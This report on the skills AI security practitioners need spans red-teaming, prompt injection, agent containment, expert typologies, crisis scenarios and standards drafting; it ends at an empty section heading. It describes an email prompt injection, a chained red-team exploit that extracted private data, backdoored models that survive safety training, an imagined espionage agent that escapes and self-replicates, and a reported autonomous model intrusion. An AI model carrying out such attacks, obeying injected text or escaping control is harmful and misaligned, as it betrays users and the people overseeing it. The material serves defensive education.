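# Skills and training for AI security practitioners

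## What is AI security work?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and of limiting the harm that attackers can do with AI or that faulty AI agents can do on their own. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email, as well as producing text. The work grew out of cybersecurity, which studies how intruders get into computers and how to keep them out, and machine learning, which builds models that learn from data. Lawyers, auditors and intelligence officers now do this work too. A practitioner is anyone whose job includes AI security, such as a bank's auditor who inspects the firm that supplies its chatbot, or an engineer who guards that firm's servers. The engineer is a technical specialist, meaning a practitioner trained mainly in machine learning or cybersecurity. A policy specialist, such as a civil servant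 who drafts rules for reporting AI incidents, has trained mainly in law, regulation, standards, governance or national security policy.

### A narrow and a wide meaning

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) places the field where cybersecurity and AI meet. Its five examples of the work are protecting the critical assets of AI systems, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, writing security and compliance standards, using AI to improve defensive tools, and containing AI agents that may turn out to be malicious. The most important assets to protect are model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model gets the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of work and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

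Governments often use "AI security" more broadly. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. Only cyberattacks fall clearly within the narrow meaning. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners on an equally broad field, including military uses of AI, intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Some bodies cover both meanings. The Laboratory for AI Security Research's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the laboratory's remit as threats "to and from AI".

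Gekker and colleagues know about the wider usage but mostly set it aside. An exception is the project their panel rated most important, a United States strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. The difference matters for a discussion of skills because two people who both describe their field as AI security may have almost no knowledge in common if one encrypts model weights and the other assesses nerve-agent programmes. Only the narrow meaning describes a recognisable kind of work.

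### From fooling classifiers to containing agents

The oldest part of the field is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of its first decade, describes attackers who tamper with either a model's training data or the inputs it receives after training. Spam filters were an early target. In 2013, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image (*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, 2023). The usual method is to calculate how changing each pixel affects the model's error, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.

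Practitioners could write down the threat model for such an attack in a line. A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and how they might do it. Here, the attacker wants a wrong label and may shift each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Success was also easy to measure, because the tester only had to count the mistakes. This period gave the field its mathematics and the habit of stating an attacker's powers exactly, but not many solutions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. The knowledge also did not spread far into industry. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems.

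Successful attacks are harder to define for language models, from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, than for classifiers. A classifier has one task and a wrong answer is plainly wrong, but a chatbot produces free text on any subject, so someone has to decide whether a given reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers also have no natural limit, since they can type anything and, if they have the weights, alter the model itself. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge the replies, and it may count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Companies change their models without notice, so one team often cannot repeat another's result. As of 2025, Rando and colleagues still found human experts better than automated methods at finding the worst attacks.

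AI security work came to include red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with permission. A red-teamer might pose as a scammer and try to get a chatbot to run the scam. This takes judgement. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data and testing company Scale AI, tells testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, to score the request separately from the reply, and to treat the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. It then recommends testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, with cyber experts judging whether what it built is dangerous. On Scale AI's 1,849 misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time,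 and the best two less than 1%.

Once companies connected models to email, databases and other tools, attackers could target the whole system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team began in 2018 with ordinary software flaws and attacks on classifiers, and moved on to assistants built around language models after Bing Chat appeared in February 2023. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations. The paper's standard example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and display a malicious link. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. It works because language models often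 fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are processing.

One of the team's real operations chained several such steps. Using handwritten prompts in a language that was rare in the model's training data, the testers discovered the names of internal functions. They then used a handwritten prompt injection to produce a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that simple techniques often work as well as the calculations of the classifier era, sometimes better, and that a tester gains more from understanding the whole system. That includes the people around it. The same model carries far more risk when a hospital uses it to summarise patient records than when a novelist uses it for ideas. Recognising this takes socio-technical skills, the ability to analyse technology together with the people and organisations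 that use it.

AI agents also create a security risk because an attacker who can steer one gains the use of a capable system that already has inside access. Gekker and colleagues observe that an agent may hold wide permissions on a private network, work at machine speed and coordinate with copies of itself, though it cannot plug in a USB stick or follow an employee through a locked door. Companies usually manage trusted insiders by watching a few people closely, and outsiders by giving many users very little access. Neither approach suits agents, so practitioners must decide what each agent can access, keep records of what it does, and be able to cut it off. These controls are needed even when no human attacker is involved, because an agent can start to cause damage while pursuing an innocent task.

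### The jobs

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it about their daily work. One safety researcher began by reading about new AI technology and possible threats. He then designed a test plan with his colleagues, set up the test environment, simulated attacks, analysed the system's responses, and sent a report with suggested fixes to the departments concerned. An engineer on a fashion app described a team whose members each attack a different part every day, and which then works out where to make repairs. The job was narrower on a social media platform, where four people each watched for an assigned list of keywords and discussed little else.

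Traditionally, a red team attacks and a separate blue team defends, but several of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed did both. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and the study excluded testers whose work did not concern harm to users, so a veteran team hunting for stolen credentials may well work differently. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of the practice as structured testing for flaws, usually in controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation, but notes that the field has no consensus on scope or on criteria for assessment. Some of the work is also moving outside the companies. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes a Microsoft alliance that brings in universities and regional experts.

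The closest evidence of what security engineers at AI companies do is the material employers write for applicants, which lists duties but not how much time each takes. Anthropic's *Team Pillars* describes engineers who issue and replace credentials, the digital keys that admit people and programs, and who control access to model weights, customer data and training datasets. They must also provide identities for agents that work on research tasks unattended for hours, which older access control systems did not allow for. A security programme post at Anthropic connects this engineering to the company's public commitments. Whoever holds it interprets the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for more capable models, and coordinates the work needed to meet them across the security, infrastructure, research and compliance teams.

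A threat intelligence analyst studies attackers. The job requires intelligence skills, meaning the ability to assess adversaries from incomplete evidence and to counter spying and insider threats. For example, given three odd logins and a warning from another company, the analyst has to judge whether the most likely cause is a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a careless colleague, and how confident to be in that judgment. At an AI company, this work overlaps with incident response. Anthropic has sought to hire a detection and response engineer to monitor for threats and lead investigations of both external attacks and insiders.

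Auditors check whether an organisation is as secure as it claims to be. Gekker and colleagues propose that auditors read documents, interview staff, sample records, run technical tests and write up the findings on a standard template. The tests matter most, because a company can have an excellent written policy on access to its model weights and a server that does not enforce it. Parts of this job do not exist yet. Gekker and colleagues concede that auditors have no reliable tools for many attacks specific to AI, and that specialists disagree about what to test.

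The standards writer decides what the auditor will check. Gekker and colleagues reduce the task to asking which components need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is enough. They suggest drawing a grid of security objectives, such as isolation and redundancy, against components, such as hardware, data and models, and then working through each cell. For instance, duplicate hardware may be worth its cost only in critical infrastructure, while software containers should be isolated from one another everywhere. Much of the skill is in the wording, because an auditor can't measure whether weights are "adequately protected". A good standard specifies the encryption, the access controls and how quickly a monitor must detect an intrusion.

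Employers and teachers in this field need to define what a competent person can do and then test for it. A competency framework is a published list of the tasks, knowledge and skills that a kind of work requires. An entry for a security engineer might be replacing a compromised credential without interrupting a service. One popular test is the capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text, for example by tricking a practice chatbot into revealing a password. Whether a high score predicts good work depends on the contest's validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A contest whose scores depend on speed at solving puzzles would have low validity as a test of writing clear audit reports.

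### How the field set its priorities

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, is also one of several attempts by the field to decide what to work on first. Researchers from RAND, an American research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the study in stages. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) had drawn up an agenda for AI agents a year earlier in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, and D'Amico (2026) reports on a two-day meeting at the US National Academies with a similar purpose in *Securing AI Systems*.

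They invited 30 experts to scoping interviews and five accepted. From notes of these conversations, which nobody recorded, they made a preliminary list of 60 projects. A workshop of 14 people then added ideas, merged duplicates and rated each project for importance. Seven participants came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The organisers classed eight as experts in cybersecurity and AI, three in AI policy and national security, and three in both. Seven further experts, out of about 20 invited, scored how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way. The study combined the results in a formula:

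cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 represents the new project, which gets the same share of the credit as each existing project. Specifications for elite red-teaming, for example, scored lower than confidential computing for importance (18.00 against 42.73) but higher for cost-effectiveness (1.27 against 0.02). Confidential computing uses hardware to protect weights and data while a computer is processing them. A shared hub of resources and training materials scored highest for cost-effectiveness. The final list of 18 areas also includes intelligence sharing and staff vetting.

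These figures are less precise than they look. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so a single 5 counts for as much as ten 4s. Participants could also skip projects. The deterrence strategy ranked first with an average of 46.89, which only one set of votes can produce: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, from nine people. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the average would have fallen to 36.89 and the project would have ranked seventh in the list as it stood before the researchers merged overlapping projects. The order within the top ten therefore means very little, although the list as a whole may still be a fair record of what the participants thought urgent.

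It is harder to know whether others would agree. Gekker and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and acknowledge that this may have skewed the sample. They also could not count confidential work in companies and governments. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* cites input from more than 20 experts, but that total is accurate only if it includes the seven people who scored effort. At most 14 judged importance. By comparison, the *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) drew on 53 specialists, each of whom rated some of 105 technical research areas.

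Some of the authors also have a financial interest in the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the resulting agenda calls for red-teaming specifications, audit protocols and security standards. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing agents. The authors disclose all this, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations. Reviewers can catch recommendations that go beyond the evidence, but they can't determine what a panel convened by people without a financial interest would have chosen.

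The panel also rated projects, not skills. Individual authors wrote the detailed chapters afterwards, drawing on the workshop and their own knowledge. They, not the panel, described what expertise each project needs and made the case for mixing machine learning and cybersecurity people.

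## What technical skills does AI security need?

Cybersecurity specialists and machine learning specialists look for different problems in the same system. Suppose a shop connects a chatbot to its order database and asks a specialist from each field to make the system safe.

### What each specialist knows

The cybersecurity specialist would start with the attack surface, meaning every point where an outsider could get in or take data out. Here that includes the chat window, the database, the staff accounts and the software that connects them. The specialist would then turn to access control, the rules for who and what may read or change each part. A chatbot that looks up one customer's order should not hold a password that opens every customer's record. The specialist also knows incident response, which means detecting an intrusion, containing it, repairing the damage and finding out how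 it happened. If a manager doubts that a flaw matters, the specialist can build a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration of how an attacker could use it.

The machine learning specialist would ask how the developer trained the model, which examples the shop used to adapt it, and how it tends to fail. A chatbot may invent a refund policy even when no one is attacking it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly under ordinary conditions and that attackers can craft input to get the results they want. Measuring such failures takes statistics. If the chatbot reveals another customer's address in 1 conversation out of 100, a tester who holds 100 conversations still has a 37% chance of seeing no leak (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The tester would need about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%.

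A cybersecurity specialist, by contrast, would conclude from the same 1% leak rate that the addresses will get out, because an attacker can write a program that holds 10,000 conversations and then repeats whatever worked.

Gekker and colleagues similarly contrast machine learning researchers, who think in terms of evaluations, benchmarks and scaling laws (which relate a model's performance to its size and training), with cybersecurity practitioners, who analyse particular systems and demonstrate particular flaws. In their account, a threat model from the researchers alone may be too abstract to act on, and one from the practitioners alone may be too narrow to anticipate how threats will change. This is plausible, but they cite no comparison of mixed teams with unmixed ones.

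### Problems that need both

One example is the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose, a sealed device that stores a model's weights and runs the model inside. Hardware specialists can make the casing detect tampering and leave out the operating system and other general-purpose software that attackers usually exploit. But people still have to use the model, and every answer reveals something about it. With enough answers, a rival can train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation, without touching the device.

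The designers could return only the few most likely next words, add noise to the output or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Each measure could make the model less useful, and judging by how much takes machine learning knowledge. Gekker and colleagues expect this part of the project to need hardware security researchers, machine learning theorists and experts in differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published results reveal about the data behind them. They think the complete device is probably several years from production.

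Companies often require two people to approve a risky action. Security engineers know this rule well, but they need some knowledge of how AI models are trained to see why it can fail when the reviewers are AI agents. If each reviewer misses one harmful action in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one in a hundred. But two agents trained on similar data may fall for the same trick, and if their mistakes coincide completely, the pair still misses one in ten. Gekker and colleagues prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property.

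Incident responders also need new skills. A company that uses someone else's model can disconnect it and call the supplier. The supplier has options that traditional responders never had to learn, such as halting fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), restoring an earlier saved version or retraining the model. The right choice depends on whether the cause was a stolen password, poisoned training data or the model's own behaviour. Elite red teams need the same range of knowledge because they test ordinary networks as well as the systems that train and run models.

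Few people are experts in both security and machine learning. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) profiles one, Sella Nevo, an information security expert who led a Google team that used machine learning to forecast floods. Lucas, in *AI Security Interviews*, advises employers to hire for whichever skill their organisation lacks and teach the other on the job.

That takes time, which a government in a crisis does not have, according to officials and practitioners interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, IAPS and Cambridge ERA. Interviewees said that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field are exceedingly rare. One thought US cyber agencies were especially short of staff who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

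### Eight kinds of technical expert

O’Brien and colleagues, writing for US officials, propose a reserve corps of outside experts whom the officials might need within days or weeks of a national security crisis. They define AI security talent broadly, as people with the technical expertise to identify, mitigate and respond to AI-related risks to national security. Their Typology of AI Security Talent sorts these people into eight categories. It is a starting point for listing staff and finding gaps, but it doesn't set skill levels as a full competency framework would. Matching employers to the categories takes some inference because O’Brien and colleagues describe employers by sector.

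Foundational researchers and safety engineers study why models behave as they do and develop ways to control them. They must understand how training shapes behaviour and be familiar with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If a model began to hide its reasoning, they would try to explain why and make the reasoning visible again. They work at leading AI companies, universities and non-profits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI.

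**Model evaluation and red-teaming.** Evaluators find out what a model can do and where it fails. After an incident, they also try to trace a harmful output to the model's weights, the prompt or later fine-tuning. They need to be good at designing experiments, because a badly designed test can make a capable model look harmless. Evaluators work at AI companies and at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The US government's main evaluation group is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had slightly more than 20 staff when O'Brien and colleagues wrote.

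**Multi-agent interactions and safety.** Agents that behave well separately can cause trouble together. Two pricing agents, for example, might keep raising their prices in response to each other. Specialists diagnose such spirals, collusion, and attacks by one agent on another, and redesign how the agents communicate. They need to know agent behaviour and network design. O’Brien and colleagues name no organisation devoted to this work, but report that teams at the leading AI companies often cover the whole typology.

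**Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring.** These engineers monitor the behavior and computing use of deployed models, restore earlier versions if necessary, and shut models down safely. They must know the software that runs models and the chips underneath, including controls built into the chips. They are most likely to work for the AI companies and cloud providers that operate the machines.

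**Adversarial defence** specialists protect models against tampering. They look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a specific trigger switches on, and try to remove them without damaging the rest of the model. The knowledge they need comes from adversarial machine learning, so many of the experts are in universities. The US government has also funded research, including a programme on backdoors at IARPA, the research agency of its intelligence services.

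**Application-layer security and abuse prevention** means protecting the product around a model. This includes resisting prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), limiting how fast users can send requests, and securing the interfaces other programs use to reach the model. The work requires ordinary software security skills and a feel for how models respond to hostile text. Technology companies and AI start-ups hire for these skills, and any firm with its own chatbot may need them.

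**Data integrity and forensics** experts find out where training data came from, whether anyone tampered with it and whether it contains secrets. If a model had learned to overlook one kind of fraud, they would search for the mislabelled examples that caused this. They need skills in data engineering and statistics. They have to do much of this work at the model's developer, which holds the training data.

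**Systems safety and risk governance.** Practitioners in this last category check a model's security controls against published standards and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They need enough engineering knowledge to tell whether a documented control actually works. Employers include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes American technical standards and houses CAISI, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

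The detailed table in the report's appendix has a ninth row, security engineering. It covers storing weights, controlling access, protecting data centres, and signing data and weights so users can check that nobody has altered them. The main text has no such category and places the security of weights under adversarial defence. The row describes much of what Anthropic's security engineers do and is the part of the typology closest to traditional cybersecurity.

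### A compromised guard on the power grid

O'Brien and colleagues test the typology against seven imagined crises. In one, several American grid operators share an AI system that detects cyberattacks and responds to them on its own. It did well in testing and early use. Then operators notice small, unexplained changes in power flow. The changes become more frequent, but the system keeps reporting that all is clear. It has also stopped flagging a type of probe against industrial equipment that it used to catch. A week earlier, a foreign state known for its cyberweapons invaded an American ally.

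The operators find no malware and no sign of a break-in, but they suspect the system has a backdoor. If they leave it on, it may help the attackers. If they switch it off, each operator returns to its older defences and loses the shared monitoring just when the grid may be under attack. Either choice could endanger lives, as damage to the grid in a 2021 winter storm caused more than 200 deaths.

The federal government sends in experts from six of the eight categories, all except application-layer security and governance. O'Brien and colleagues do not assign the tasks to particular experts, but the listed competencies suggest who would do each one.

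Engineers would begin the diagnosis by recovering records of what the system received and how it responded. These would show whether the system received the probes but stayed silent, or a broken connection kept them from arriving. Evaluators could then present similar probes to an isolated copy to find out when it stays silent. Data specialists would trace who supplied the training data and who could have altered the model before installation. Foundational researchers would look inside the model for what triggers the silence. Other investigators on the task force would have to rule out an insider. In the scenario, this work leads to a strong suspicion of a backdoor but does not prove there is one.

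The system has to be contained without cutting off the power. Engineers build a way for human operators to overrule the system and a switch that turns it off. Evaluators turn what they have learned into a quick check for other infrastructure that may have the same problem. Multi-agent specialists are less clearly needed, because the detailed version describes a single system. They would matter if the system runs as several copies that exchange information, or sends commands to other automated tools, because someone would then have to work out which connections to cut.

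The adversarial defence specialists first try to map the backdoor and remove it, but they may not succeed. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into models persisted through later safety training. Hardening the system could also weaken it as a defence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that making such defences harder to fool often reduces their accuracy. The task force therefore plans to replace the system. Data specialists could vet the new model's training data and evaluators could test the model itself, but only grid engineers, whom the typology leaves out, can say how to switch systems without cutting off power.

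### Which skills the scenarios call for

The other six crises are just as varied. A company's model pieces together secrets about American spy satellites from public information. A military warning system raises false alarms and bypasses the analysts who should check them. An AI agent that US intelligence built for espionage escapes from a test and copies itself across networks. Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design. Someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to create a pathogen. A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get it into a reservoir.

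O’Brien and colleagues list the experts that each crisis would require:

| Category | Satellite secrets | False alarms | Power grid | Escaped agent | Stolen weights | Pathogen | Toxic chemical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Foundational research | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 4 |
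| Engineering and hardware | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 4 |
| Risk governance | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 1 |
| Application-layer security | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Evaluation and red-teaming appears in every scenario, partly because O'Brien and colleagues define it to include forensic work after an incident, which any crisis requires. The result is still useful to an official who can call only a few people. Even the stolen-weights scenario, which has the shortest list, requires someone who can assess how dangerous the model is.

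The zero for application-layer security is less convincing. In the pathogen scenario, the experts have to make models more resistant to the jailbreak the attacker used. The typology places jailbreak resistance under application-layer security, yet the scenario does not list that category. No scenario lists security engineering either, although the experts must prevent further theft of weights in one and harden computing clusters in another. Applying the appendix table strictly would give application-layer security a score of at least one and security engineering at least two.

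The choice of scenarios also affects the totals. O'Brien and colleagues collected suggestions from practitioners and kept crises that were plausible within two to five years, were the federal government's responsibility and would benefit from more AI experts than the government already has. These criteria favour strange failures of powerful models over leaks that a company could fix itself. O'Brien and colleagues present the crises as illustrations and do not treat them as equally likely, so a government can't use the totals to decide how many people of each kind to recruit.

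Governance scores low for another reason. The typology covers only technical experts, and O'Brien and colleagues expect them to join teams that already include people who know how government agencies work together. When the military system raises false alarms, technical experts can explain why it went wrong, but someone else has to decide whether commanders should ignore the system while a real attack remains possible. That decision may matter more than any repair to the model, but the count doesn't include it.

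### Everyday work in companies

Most companies are more likely to deal with a chatbot that follows hidden instructions, an assistant that shows one customer another's data, or an agent with too much access than to hunt for a foreign backdoor in a power grid. Many are still at an early stage of securing AI. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

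Most of the advice these firms receive is about application-layer security. Gartner's *Four Critical Threats Requiring Urgent Improvements from Cybersecurity Leaders* (2026) tells security chiefs to filter out malicious prompts, watch for abnormal behaviour, test for prompt injection throughout development and use the results to improve the controls on running systems. The recruitment firm Morgan Philips similarly describes an AI security engineer as someone who assesses threats such as prompt injection, data leaks and model theft, and designs controls for applications built on language models. The required knowledge includes cloud security, encryption and identity management (controlling who may use what). Such lists are only a rough guide to daily work, but they include skills that barely feature in the crisis scenarios.

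To prevent data leaks, a practitioner needs to trace how information moves through a system. If an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract, for example, the practitioner needs to know whether the supplier keeps the text, whether anyone can use it for training, and whether the assistant could reveal it when another employee asks a question. Encryption and access rules address part of this risk, but the rest depends on how the model retrieves and reproduces text it has processed.

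Setting permissions for agents takes more judgement. An agent that books travel needs access to a calendar and a spending limit, but the employee who delegates the job may also have access to payroll. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with only the permissions its task requires. Asking a person to approve every step doesn't work, because tired reviewers start to approve everything. One alternative is to let the agent act provisionally and undo its work if a reviewer objects. The practitioner then has to know which actions can be undone, such as making a draft booking, and which can't, such as sending an email outside the company.

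Some organisations address ordinary and critical uses of AI together. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, divides the work into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST's examples of systems to secure include power grids that use AI to balance loads and customer service departments that use it to answer initial enquiries, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

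Routine work, such as testing models and patching software, can also turn into a crisis. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. According to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, OpenAI confirmed that one of its unpublished models was involved, running in an internal evaluation with weakened safeguards against hacking. The imagined espionage agent also escapes during a test, though it goes further by copying itself across several countries. Anyone who runs such evaluations therefore needs a cybersecurity specialist's knowledge of how to isolate a system. Basic maintenance matters as well. In the same month, the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first extortion attack run entirely by a language model, which got in through an unpatched internet-facing service.

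## What policy and socio-technical skills does AI security need?

An engineer can patch an internet-facing service, but someone else usually decides who has to patch, by when, and who will check. These are policy decisions, and the well-documented WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much depends on them. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer so that attackers can demand payment to unlock it. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The attack involved no AI, but Gekker and colleagues use it to illustrate how analysts should think about AI-enabled attacks.

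A patch already existed. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and ambulance services. None of the 88 passed, and NHS Digital had no power to make them fix anything.

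### Requirements that someone can check

A policy specialist who writes a security requirement has to state who must do what, and how an auditor could tell whether they have done it. Standards bodies have strict conventions for this. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The drafting rules ban "must" except in quotations, presumably so that nobody reads it as stronger than "shall". The standard names who is primarily responsible for each of its 13 principles, and it exempts systems that academics build only for research. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

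*FprEN ISO 17007* (2026), issued through the European standards committee CEN, contains guidance on drafting standards, codes and regulations so that an assessor can use them. ETSI's headings show why this is difficult, since they call for "appropriate" testing and "proper" disposal of data and models. The detailed provisions and the companion document have to define those words in terms of things an assessor can observe.

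Gekker and colleagues want a monitoring standard to set a detection speed, a maximum false alarm rate and how much of the system the monitor must cover. Choosing these figures takes arithmetic. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the fastest link out of the data centre carries 10 gigabits a second. A thief could copy everything in about 13 minutes (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds), so a rule that allows an hour for detection would be too slow to prevent the theft. If staff and programs open the protected files 100,000 times a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than a small team can investigate. A policy specialist can get the file size, link speed and number of file openings from engineers, but must know to ask for them.

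### Building a standard with the firms that must follow it

Some obstacles to meeting a security standard are visible only to the people who will have to comply with it. A check that takes a tenth of a second is harmless when someone logs in, but could severely slow a training run if it interrupts every step. Gekker and colleagues want security engineers and the teams that run training to agree on an acceptable delay for each stage, and standards bodies to look for such obstacles before publishing.

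ETSI's standard went through several rounds of drafting and comment. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), it grew out of guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and a British government code of practice, which drew comments from hundreds of organisations and from government departments in more than 20 countries. ETSI's committee on securing AI turned this material into a technical specification and added a guide that applies the rules to particular cases, such as a hospital chatbot that books appointments and a law firm that combines an open model with confidential casework. National standards bodies from over 30 European countries then commented on the text before ETSI adopted it as a full European Standard in December 2025.

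This is ETSI's own account, and it lists the participants without showing what their comments changed. Firms also have an interest in weak rules. A policy specialist running such a consultation has to distinguish a real engineering limit from a wish to save money, for example by asking the firm to measure the delay or propose another control that gives the same protection. Small firms may have nobody to send to the meetings.

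### Legal powers and the agencies that hold them

Before a government can respond to an attack, someone has to know what the law allows. Gekker and colleagues propose surveying the legal powers the United States could use against hostile acts towards its AI industry, and listing the gaps that need new legislation or executive action. The policy specialist would start with one act, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights, and list the possible responses. For each response, the specialist would note which agency holds the power, what the agency must show before using it, and whom the power does not cover.

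The United States used two such powers in response to WannaCry. Prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with conspiracy to commit computer fraud and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. On the same day, the Treasury announced sanctions against him and his employer under an existing executive order. Park is presumed innocent, and convicting him would require him to appear in court, but the sanctions needed no trial. A similar survey of the NHS before the attack would have found that NHS Digital could inspect hospitals but not give them orders.

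Government agencies must also agree to use the powers they hold. Gekker and colleagues observe that no American office is responsible for extending the country's deterrence policy to AI. An official who took this on would have to bring in the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense. The official would then make the case for acting now, draft wording they could all accept and see it through each approval. Researchers outside government can help by working out beforehand which hostile acts deserve which level of response.

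The process should produce a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, and a short, deliberately vaguer public declaration. A government that publishes an exact penalty for every act gives up the freedom to respond differently when a case doesn't fit. People used to removing every ambiguity from technical standards therefore need to learn to leave some in the declaration.

Agencies also need to rehearse their response plans. The Department of Health had a plan that assigned roles for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. WannaCry began on a Friday morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and became the single point of coordination at 6:45 pm. The National Audit Office found that local organisations meanwhile reported the attack to various bodies, including the police. Many had lost their email or switched it off, so staff used personal phones and WhatsApp. A rehearsal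 without email could have exposed this dependence on it before the attack.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Some trusts that WannaCry had not infected shut down their own systems as a precaution, because central advice had not reached them in time. They could not know whether they would be infected, and how sure they needed to be depended on the costs of shutting down needlessly and of staying online and being infected. If a shutdown costs £1 million and would prevent £10 million of damage, then on those figures alone it is worth doing once the chance of infection passes 10% (1 ÷ 10), well before a manager has proof.

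Sanctions against a foreign government need stronger evidence, since a wrong accusation is hard to take back and could lead to retaliation. Gekker and colleagues note that American officials can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but find it harder to prove this in public. A deterrence policy must therefore specify how the government will act when the accused state denies responsibility.

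Researchers who want to inform such decisions need to know what officials will accept. Gekker and colleagues advise them to work with policy professionals from the start, because officials have their own formats and standards of evidence. They also ask researchers to separate what a tool could do in theory from what attackers have achieved with it. An official may reasonably order more testing based on a laboratory result, but would want more evidence before banning a model.

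### Tracing a capability to its effects

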